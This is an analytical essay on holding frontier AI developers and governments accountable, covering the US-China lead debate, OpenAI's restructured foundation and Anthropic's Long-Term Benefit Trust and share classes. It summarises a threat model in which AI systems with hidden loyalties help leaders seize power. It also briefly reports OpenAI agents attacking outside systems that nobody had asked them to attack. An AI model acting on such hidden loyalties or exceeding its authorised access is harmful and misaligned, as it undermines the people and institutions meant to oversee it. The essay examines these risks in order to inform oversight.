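# Who supervises the supervisors: accountability for AI developers and governments in democracies that lead in frontier AI

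## Why a democratic lead in AI leaves the question of accountability open

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, help with research and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies train them, and the best known, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Their closest rivals are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The size of the American lead depends on the measure. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House report that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI runs on, and an account in *Fortune* that American models are only months ahead in performance.

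A democratic lead in AI means that democratic countries, in practice mainly the United States, have more capable AI than authoritarian ones. Many politicians and AI executives think this lead is worth protecting. Their usual argument is that a democratic government is accountable to voters, courts and a free press, so a powerful technology is safer in its hands than in those of the Chinese Communist Party. To be accountable, an actor must explain its conduct to someone independent who can judge it and impose consequences. Critics reply that being ahead of China does not by itself constrain the American companies that build the systems or the state agencies that use them. Some of the lead's strongest supporters accept much of this reply, so the disagreement is narrower than it first looks.

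### The case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the fullest case for a democratic lead in AI. He has a stake in it, since the policies he recommends would hold back his Chinese competitors. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He doubts that other states could defend themselves if one state's military had such a system and they had nothing comparable. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

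He also worries about repression. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit, because software could read a whole country's communications to identify the disloyal, and drones could replace conscripts who might refuse to shoot. He adds that each generation of AI helps to design the next, so whoever takes the lead could become very hard to catch.

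From this he concludes that democracies should deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he calls perhaps the most important single action available. He says they should also supply AI to their own armed forces and intelligence services. In the June essay he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and withhold them from adversaries. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home, so the democratic lead Amodei advocates comes with conditions.

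OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) describes democracies as "uniquely positioned" to see that companies develop powerful AI responsibly, because they can combine innovation with public accountability, independent oversight and the ability to correct course through elected government. It also holds that democratic governments must set the rules, not any company acting alone. The paper proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, should evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, so each developer would still decide whether to release its own model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

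Anthropic gives a further reason in a May 2026 paper on how the rivalry might stand in 2028: the countries that lead can shape the rules and norms for everyone else. The Trump administration has been blunter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026), and Kumari quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

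The case for an American lead in AI combines two claims. The first is that the world would be worse off with the Chinese government ahead than with the American government ahead. The second, inferred from the first, is that power in American hands would be under control. One can accept the first claim and still doubt that the second follows from it.

### The reply, premise by premise

Set out as an argument, the reply goes like this:

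1. A lead in AI is a relation between states. It affects what one country can do to another, or deter another from doing.
2. Restraint at home comes from elsewhere: laws that cover the conduct, courts that can hear a complaint, and overseers who know enough to object.
3. Those restraints have always had help from practical obstacles. A government that wanted to do something drastic needed thousands of cooperative soldiers and officials, and watching everybody cost too much.
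4. AI can remove those obstacles faster than legislatures rewrite the laws that took them for granted.
5. The leading country has the most capable AI, so it is among the first places where the obstacles can disappear.

If all this is true, a democracy's lead in AI does not ensure that the people who hold it are accountable, and it increases the harm that could result if they are not.

An autocracy that could dominate the United States militarily could also put an end to American courts and elections, so keeping it from getting ahead seems to protect domestic accountability from outside threats. A democratic lead may therefore be necessary for accountability, but it isn't sufficient. Amodei notes that even a stable balance between several AI powers would leave each of them free to repress its own population, and so concedes that balancing power between states is a different problem from balancing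 it within them.

Someone who wants to seize power illegally has usually needed many accomplices, such as soldiers and officials, and many more people willing to stand aside. Any of them may refuse or talk. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), argues that advanced AI could do the accomplices' work. A leader could fill the army or the civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Developers or officials could build a hidden loyalty into models that other people then adopt. A small group could keep the strongest tools for strategy, hacking or weapons design to itself. According to the paper, heads of state, generals and company executives could all attempt to seize power this way, even in established democracies.

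This is a threat model, and nobody has carried out such a coup. Much of it also depends on a government first handing so much work to AI that the remaining humans no longer matter. Still, whether that happens is a matter of procurement and law, which a legislature can influence if it knows about them in time.

On the cost of watching people, the January essay has a simple example. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record every conversation that takes place in public. Until recently this hardly mattered, because nobody could have sorted through the recordings. AI could transcribe them and connect them into a picture of what most citizens think and whom they support. No law changes anywhere in the example. The only thing that changes is the price of analysis, and with it goes a protection that no one had ever needed to write down. (He makes a similar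 point in June about personal data that agencies can already buy from companies.)

Amodei also ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their existing political power and their record of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries that only host large data centres, and AI companies. He compares democracies to an immune system that the world needs against autocracies, and warns that an immune system can turn on the body. His specific fear is that AI tools need so few people to run them that a handful of officials could get round the usual safeguards. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is probably inadequate for AI companies. By June he was writing that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of such systems, and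 he offered Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one partial answer.

So Amodei, the most prominent advocate of the lead, accepts most of the premises, and the remaining dispute is over how the limits would work. His general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". For autonomous weapons, he suggests that a court or a legal review panel could enforce the rule by holding an off switch. He would ban the domestic use of these weapons and would support new civil-liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. For other uses of AI, the rule doesn't specify who would decide whether an agency had broken it, and an agency left to judge its own conduct will tend to clear itself.

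Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that worrying about AI in the wrong hands misses the main danger, which is that autonomous systems are slipping outside the categories of legal and illegal altogether, under democracies and dictatorships alike. An algorithm has no legal personality, no intentions that a court recognises and no fear of sanctions. This argument seems too broad, because courts have long held people responsible for machines and animals, which aren't legal persons either, by asking who owned or released them. Veitch also makes a narrower point that is harder to dismiss, taken from Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission. Governments are customers of the companies they regulate, often for security and surveillance, and this makes them reluctant to disclose how the technology works. They therefore have a reason to withhold information from their own overseers.

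### How the lead becomes an argument against checks

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He changed his mind because AI had begun to contribute heavily to building its own successors, and because over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

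According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), a critical reading of Amodei's essay, his plan lets companies in democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. If American models were eight months ahead, for example, American companies could spend up to eight months on extra testing and safety work. Export controls add to that time by slowing the Chinese projects. This is why Amodei can ask for restraint and also, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports, for a lead "as large as possible".

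Amodei writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but the reports Kumari cites put the American lead at months. He therefore wants more time than his own rule allows, unless chip controls widen the gap (he believes they could over three to five years) or China also agrees to slow down. He doesn't expect much cooperation from China. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that he calls the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

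There is also no agreed way to measure the lead. Bauschard, who accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, asks what the lead consists of. One country may have the better model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, and a benchmark advantage can vanish with the next release. He would look for a specific gap, such as a cyberattack that one side can mount and the other can't detect. Without a clear measure, whoever estimates the lead also decides how much time the country has for oversight, and the people best placed to make that estimate are the developers and the security agencies.

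In Amodei's version of the argument, a larger lead at least leaves more room for checks, but in Trump's it does not, because staying ahead is itself the goal. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the president called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Leavy (2026) took the president's side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On this view, no lead, small or large, would justify a delay, because any lead is too valuable to risk.

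Urgency also affects who writes the rules. Amodei argues that because laws take time and AI moves quickly, companies should set standards together while legislation catches up (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Karpf (2026) objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei's essay appeared, and that each of the essay's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Amodei had offered bank supervision as a precedent for his evaluators. Karpf answers that supervisors sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

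### The case that existing checks are enough

There is considerable support for the view that present arrangements are good enough. The United States has a Bill of Rights, a statute that restricts the use of the army in domestic policing, and another that governs foreign intelligence surveillance. Voters can remove a government, and judges can rule against one. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI, which suggests that legislatures do respond. People inside the companies also speak freely. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and another who kept his job there after putting the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten per cent. It is hard to imagine either statement coming from inside a Chinese laboratory with close ties to the state. Amodei describes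 public worry about AI as democratic accountability working as it should, with some justification.

Existing law may also reach further than calls for new laws imply. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, who thinks the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm. A defender of the status quo can take that as a reason to use existing powers before creating new ones.

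New rules also have drawbacks. Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate, and they have to write rules before anyone knows which risks will matter. Amodei reports that, in Anthropic's experience with its voluntary safety framework, requirements of very little value can end up taking 95 per cent of the compliance effort. A company can revise such a framework far more easily than a legislature can revise a statute. Fixed costs for testing and audits weigh most on small firms, and large firms can lobby for rules that they already meet. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was harming start-ups. Karpf wants more regulation and Sacks wants less, but Karpf has much the same suspicion about whose practices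 would become the standard.

If governments are dangerous actors, as the reply assumes, they could also abuse a power to block AI models. In June, Amodei proposed giving the government this power, with safeguards against political favouritism, which is an admission that the risk is real.

The general checks in a democracy, such as courts, the press and elections, are real, but they depend on information. A court needs a plaintiff who knows that something happened to him, and a journalist needs a source. Elections come only every few years, and voters have to judge every issue at once. These institutions deal best with conduct that is visible and slow, while the cases that worry Amodei would happen, in his words, "very quickly, or in secret". This is at least as much a reason to get better information to existing courts and legislatures as to create new regulators.

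Whether checks would make democracies lose their lead is partly a factual question, and the evidence is mixed. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China and that this advantage is growing, and concludes that safety rules would not make the country lose the race. But NDTV reports that China has continuously narrowed the gap in models despite the chip restrictions, so a large advantage in hardware evidently doesn't guarantee an equally large one in capability.

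How much oversight slows AI development also depends on the kind of check. A duty to publish a safety policy or report an accident takes some staff time. A test that a model must pass before release could delay it by weeks or months, and a limit on the pace of training deliberately gives up some of the lead. Rules about what the state may do with AI at home, such as a ban on using autonomous weapons against citizens, barely affect the speed of development, though they may slow an agency's adoption of new tools. The argument that oversight would sacrifice the lead is therefore strongest against limits on training, but people often apply it to other checks as if it were equally strong against them.

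### Four elements of accountability

The word accountability does a lot of work in this debate, and speakers on all sides use it loosely. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave it a precise meaning in 2007, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A parliament questioning a minister fits the definition, and so does a court hearing a case against a company. A press release doesn't, since nobody can ask it to go on. For the purposes of judging AI developers and governments, the definition breaks down into four elements:

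- A standard: someone has stated in advance what the actor may and may not do.
- Information: people outside the actor's control learn what it did, early enough to act on it.
- An independent judge: a person or body that the actor can't pay, appoint or dismiss as it likes compares the conduct with the standard.
- A consequence: the judgement can change something, whether by stopping the conduct, reversing it, or costing the actor money, office or a contract.

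Bovens leaves the standard implicit, since passing judgement requires one. His definition does not require independence, but older scandals show why it should. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had standards and full access to the books of the energy company Enron, but it was not independent of Enron, which paid it millions. Enron's fraud destroyed both firms. The Swiss financial regulator, by contrast, was independent of Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns about the bank for years, but Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023.

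In their October 2026 paper, they ask who can say no to a decision about frontier AI. They want every developer, regulator and user to state publicly who inside the organisation can stop a system and who answers for letting it run. Each should also state who outside checks that decision, what that person can do if they disagree, and what happens once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. A proper answer includes a name, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or else a statement that nobody has. They distinguish answerability, the duty to explain, from accountability, which also requires that the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. They write that "the name is decoration" if a record of decisions can change nothing.

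The paper also stresses timing, which Bovens's definition doesn't settle. A judge who rules after an irreversible act can punish it but can't undo it, so the power to stop the theft of a model or an attack by agents has to exist beforehand. The paper is a proposal, and it acknowledges that none of the theories it draws on shows that its measures will work. Its questions are still useful because most real arrangements have only some of the four elements, and answering them shows what is missing.

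Several bodies could fill the judge's role, at least on paper. In the United States they include Congress, the federal courts, the Federal Trade Commission, CAISI, and the governments of California, New York and Illinois. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are also major users of AI, so somebody else has to judge them. Britain has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The European Commission enforces the AI Act on companies that sell in the European Union, including American ones. Private evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, examine models by agreement with the developers. The developers' own boards are closest to the decisions, along with the unusual bodies that OpenAI and Anthropic have placed above or beside them.

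## OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust

In an ordinary American company the directors answer to the shareholders, who elect them and can vote them out or sue them for serving other interests. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive. Courts rarely second-guess an honest and informed decision about how to make money, but they give directors less freedom to pursue other aims. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a scheme that the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, had used to try to protect its community spirit from eBay, a minority shareholder. The court held that a for-profit company can't adopt a policy of not seeking value for its shareholders. A board that held back a profitable AI model for the public's sake would therefore want a business reason too, though the risk of lawsuits or lost customers would usually be one.

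OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed this arrangement. Each is now a public benefit corporation in which a body other than the investors chooses most or all of the directors.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance that purpose against the financial interests of stockholders and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Directors who give up some profit for safety are following the charter, so a disappointed investor has a weak case against them.

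Shareholders still elect the board of a public benefit corporation unless its charter gives that right to someone else. The people its stated purpose is supposed to benefit can't enforce that purpose, because under Delaware law directors owe them no duty on account of it. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the purpose against other interests, and they must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Even then, the directors win if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

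In practice, the law lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely forces them to. Whether they do depends mostly on who appoints them.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it needed far more money than donors would give, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investment and left the nonprofit's board in control of it. Microsoft became the largest investor but did not get a vote on that board.

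On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. No shareholder could outvote them, and for a day or two the mission-controlled board seemed to work as its designers had intended. Then Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put at risk. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

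No court or regulator overruled the directors. A law firm that later reviewed the episode concluded that they had acted within their discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They lost because the staff could take their skills to Microsoft, and a nonprofit that controls an empty company controls nothing of value. A more charitable view of the staff is that they were a check on a board that had made a grave decision and wouldn't explain it. It was hard for anyone outside to choose between these readings at the time, since the directors kept their reasons to themselves. (Former directors did eventually give evidence, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026.)

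### The recapitalisation and the states' conditions

The dismissal and return of Altman set off OpenAI's effort to change its structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Two elected state officials had the legal standing to object. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, supervises charitable assets held in his state.

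Jennings opened her review in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Early in May OpenAI dropped its first plan and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Later that month, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused the petitioners of serious misconceptions about its charitable focus. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged in a statement that the company had changed its plan in discussion with the two states (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

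OpenAI's restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation held about a quarter of the equity and Microsoft held 27 per cent. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court. Both had first secured conditions, which are set out most fully in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract that neither party can end alone.

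The foundation has the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. It keeps these rights as long as it holds a special class of stock, which only its own board can give up. But almost the same people may sit on both boards. The agreement requires only that, within a year, the chair of the Safety and Security Committee and one other director serve solely on the foundation's board. Foundation directors who thought the company's board was failing would usually be judging a board they also sit on. California's remedy is annual training on how the two sets of duties differ.

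The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the foundation and the company must give it what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over safety-related actions. Its remit covers development as well as deployment, so it should extend to internal testing, where the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face began in 2026. The chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as its directors. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the balancing required of an ordinary public benefit corporation.

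The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in its own power to appoint directors, or a move of its own or the company's headquarters out of the state. A notice that leaves out material facts doesn't count, and the foundation pays for any experts the attorney general hires to examine it. Members of the foundation's board must meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior people must do so every quarter. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

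These duties give outsiders more leverage over OpenAI's board than over any other frontier developer's, but they mostly concern structure. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before weakening the committee's authority, and an attorney general who objected would still have to go to court to stop the change. The agreement does not require OpenAI to tell the state when the committee has considered halting a model or when management has ignored its advice, though the state might learn of this in the quarterly meetings.

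Opponents of the restructuring were divided over how much they had won. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped to organise letters urging the states to block it, saw two "silver linings" in the mission-only rule for safety decisions and the committee's power to halt deployments. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to do so in November 2023, but the outcome supports his conclusion.

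### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it money in its early years, and later started a competitor, xAI. He sued, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had funded. When the attorneys general let the recapitalisation go ahead, his lawyer Marc Toberoff called it "a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). "Hastily" is hard to defend, because Delaware's review had taken more than a year. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May (Fortune, 2026).

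Musk's suit had been the main attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's mission in court, but as a rival who would have gained from a weaker OpenAI, he was an awkward representative of the public interest. After the verdict, enforcement rests largely with the two attorneys general. One critic quoted by Fortune doubts that the conditions will last. If the structure made it hard to list OpenAI's shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the states to modify the agreement. OpenAI would need their consent, so whether the conditions last depends on who holds those two offices at the time and how strongly they object to changes.

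### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, and it set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust itself in 2023. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the company regarded it as "a kind of modest experiment".

The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The chair in October 2026 was Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Later trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, was among the first trustees but left in 2024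 for a post at the US government's AI testing body.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Shareholders, employees and public officials have no vote. Anthropic, however, chose the first trustees.

Their main power is to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026) worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October 2026. Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Preferred shareholders (investors from earlier funding rounds) had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

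With one seat empty, the trust's appointees were three of six directors, and under the charter the chief executive breaks a tie unless he has a conflict of interest. So for more than four months in 2026 the trust had the right to appoint a majority but did not have one, and Dario Amodei would have decided an evenly split vote. The trustees could have filled the seat at any time. Perhaps they were choosing carefully, but the trust's influence comes entirely from its four appointments, and it left one unmade while Anthropic was preparing the largest share sale in history.

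The charter entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the shares. They could then ask their directors to intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. The trustees' formal powers in the securities filing are more limited. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explains that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* cites the same filing to show that they cannot dismiss the chief executive. They can only replace directors until the board is willing to do so.

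Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The required supermajority grows over time, on the theory that the company will need firmer commitments as its technology becomes more powerful. In early October, loops could find no such override in the charter, which requires the trust's consent to convert its stock into ordinary shares, and inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors was also secret. Trustees who know that an override exists, and roughly who could use it, may act differently from trustees who can't be removed, and for three years the public could not judge how differently.

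### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record, and according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price of $83. The company had five classes of stock at its listing. Members of the public buy Class A, which has one vote a share. Class N, mainly for strategic business partners, generally has no vote. Class T is a single share that lets the trust elect four directors. Class E gives employees a vote on certain limited matters. Class F, the newest, is a single share owned by Founder LLC, whose members are seven of Anthropic's co-founders. It carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom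 the trust doesn't choose.

Founder LLC holds 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote, so Anthropic's founders can defeat a resolution even if every other shareholder supports it. Each founder has one vote inside the LLC and a majority normally decides, so any four of the seven can settle the result, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more shares doesn't dilute the 50.1 per cent, because the founders' voting power adjusts to maintain it.

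Overriding Anthropic's trust takes more than a general vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and the employees together can overrule it. The founders' decision rests with at most seven people, and four can make it if the ordinary majority rule applies (Founder LLC has higher thresholds for some decisions). The employees' decision rests with the holders of Class E shares, and no outside investor has to agree.

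Outside investors could also do little on their own. Any override that counted all general votes would need Founder LLC, because everyone else has less than half. The founders couldn't manage it alone either. If the threshold were, for illustration, two-thirds, Founder LLC's 50.1 per cent would fall 16.6 points short. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares in their own names, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares outstanding, judging by its value of about $1.1 trillion at $83 a share. If all of those could vote, the founders' own shares would add a little over six points, and somewhat more once non-voting shares are excluded. The remaining ten or so would have to come from employees or outside investors holding about a fifth of the Class A vote.

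So the trust is now well protected against a revolt of investors, which is what most people feared when Anthropic created it, but less well protected against the people it oversees. The chief executive and the president are two of the seven founders, and the employees work for them. The trust doesn't meet the standard set out earlier, that an independent judge is one the actor can't dismiss as it likes, because Anthropic can dismiss the trust if the founders and staff agree.

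Much of this could change when the founders leave. Under the final prospectus, as described in Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust keeps its own share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but says it looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body. The board would also split into three groups elected in different years, an old defence against takeovers that makes sudden change harder for anyone.

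Listing also affects who can sue. Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance competing interests if they hold $2 million of its stock, which for Anthropic is about 24,100 shares at $83 each. In an unlisted company of the same value, they would need 2 per cent of the shares, worth about $22 billion. A pension fund, or a few rich critics acting together, could now bring a case against Anthropic, though the directors would still be judged by a forgiving test. Anthropic must also publish regular accounts, and investors can sue over misleading statements in its filings, which they could hardly do over a blog post about the trust.

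Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the normal requirement of an independent committee on nominations and governance. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. As a result, a trust meant to secure independent oversight of management has allowed a manager to help choose who sits on the board.

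### Whether either body has ever blocked anything

Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust has publicly blocked a release or a contract. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether his committee had ever halted one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. When Anthropic has held back a model or turned down business, its executives have announced the decision, so those cases don't show what the trustees would have done if the executives had chosen otherwise.

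The bodies may be active despite this silence. A committee that can stop a release may get its way by asking for another month of tests, and a company may drop a risky plan because it expects a refusal. Bank supervisors do much of their work this way. But outsiders can't tell an effective committee that works quietly from one that agrees to everything, and neither company publishes anything that would help, such as how many changes its body requested each year and how many it got. Those figures would reveal no trade secrets, and OpenAI could include them in the public report it already has to make each year on progress towards its mission.

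### Investors, insiders and the people who supply the money

The strongest defence of both structures is that they counter the pressure to earn, the one most likely to corrupt a safety decision. Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public purpose. Its legal status might lead some investors to discount the stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and release and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure". Public shareholders who dislike this cannot change it by voting.

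There is also a case for an override. Five trustees who choose their own successors, and whom nobody could remove, would be a strange model of accountability. If they became foolish or fell under someone's influence, an override would be the only remedy. The trust's designers included one for roughly this reason, to protect stockholders while the experiment was new.

A legal paper that Fortune discussed in June 2026 compares the two companies and is sceptical of both. Its main concern is "Ben & Jerry's risk", named after the ice-cream maker whose independent board was supposed to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business against that board's wishes. The paper rates Anthropic's model above OpenAI's but argues that it has not resolved the underlying tension, since a supermajority of investors could end the trust. The founders'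 new share makes it harder for investors to do so and gives insiders the deciding role. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much one trusts seven people, whom Anthropic's prospectus calls "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

Critics have good grounds for saying that insiders choose the overseers. Anthropic picked the first trustees and has kept the trust's terms obscure for most of the trust's existence. OpenAI's two boards largely overlap. OpenAI's arrangement is better on this point because elected officials with no stake in the company can read its documents, question its managers and take it to court. Nobody outside Anthropic has the job of representing the public in dealings with the trust, and only shareholders can sue over the company's mission.

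The harder criticism is that employees and investors can defeat an overseer without winning a vote. OpenAI's employees did this in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic has since given its employees a formal say over some matters through Class E, and staff other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares from the first day of trading. Many of them joined because they worry about AI, so they might well side with a cautious board, though their votes would also affect the value of their own savings.

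Suppliers and lenders have another kind of leverage. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a contract that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A long pause in releasing models could therefore cost Anthropic money it needs to pay its bills, and a trustee would know this without being threatened. Mowshowitz also notes that, in the filing, Anthropic doesn't offer to slow down on its own, beyond letting in outside evaluators. It treats the rest of Amodei's proposals for pacing the frontier as something for the whole industry, and it tells investors that it will lose to its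 rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is hard to reconcile with that warning, and if the two ever conflict, the four directors chosen by the trust would have to decide which to honour.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic priced its shares above the advertised range of $70 to $78, and they rose more than 34 per cent on the first day. Investors may have concluded that a careful company is worth more in the long run, or they may equally have read the warnings about the public purpose and decided that this purpose was unlikely to cost them much.

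## Claude Mythos Preview: a company decides what is too dangerous to release

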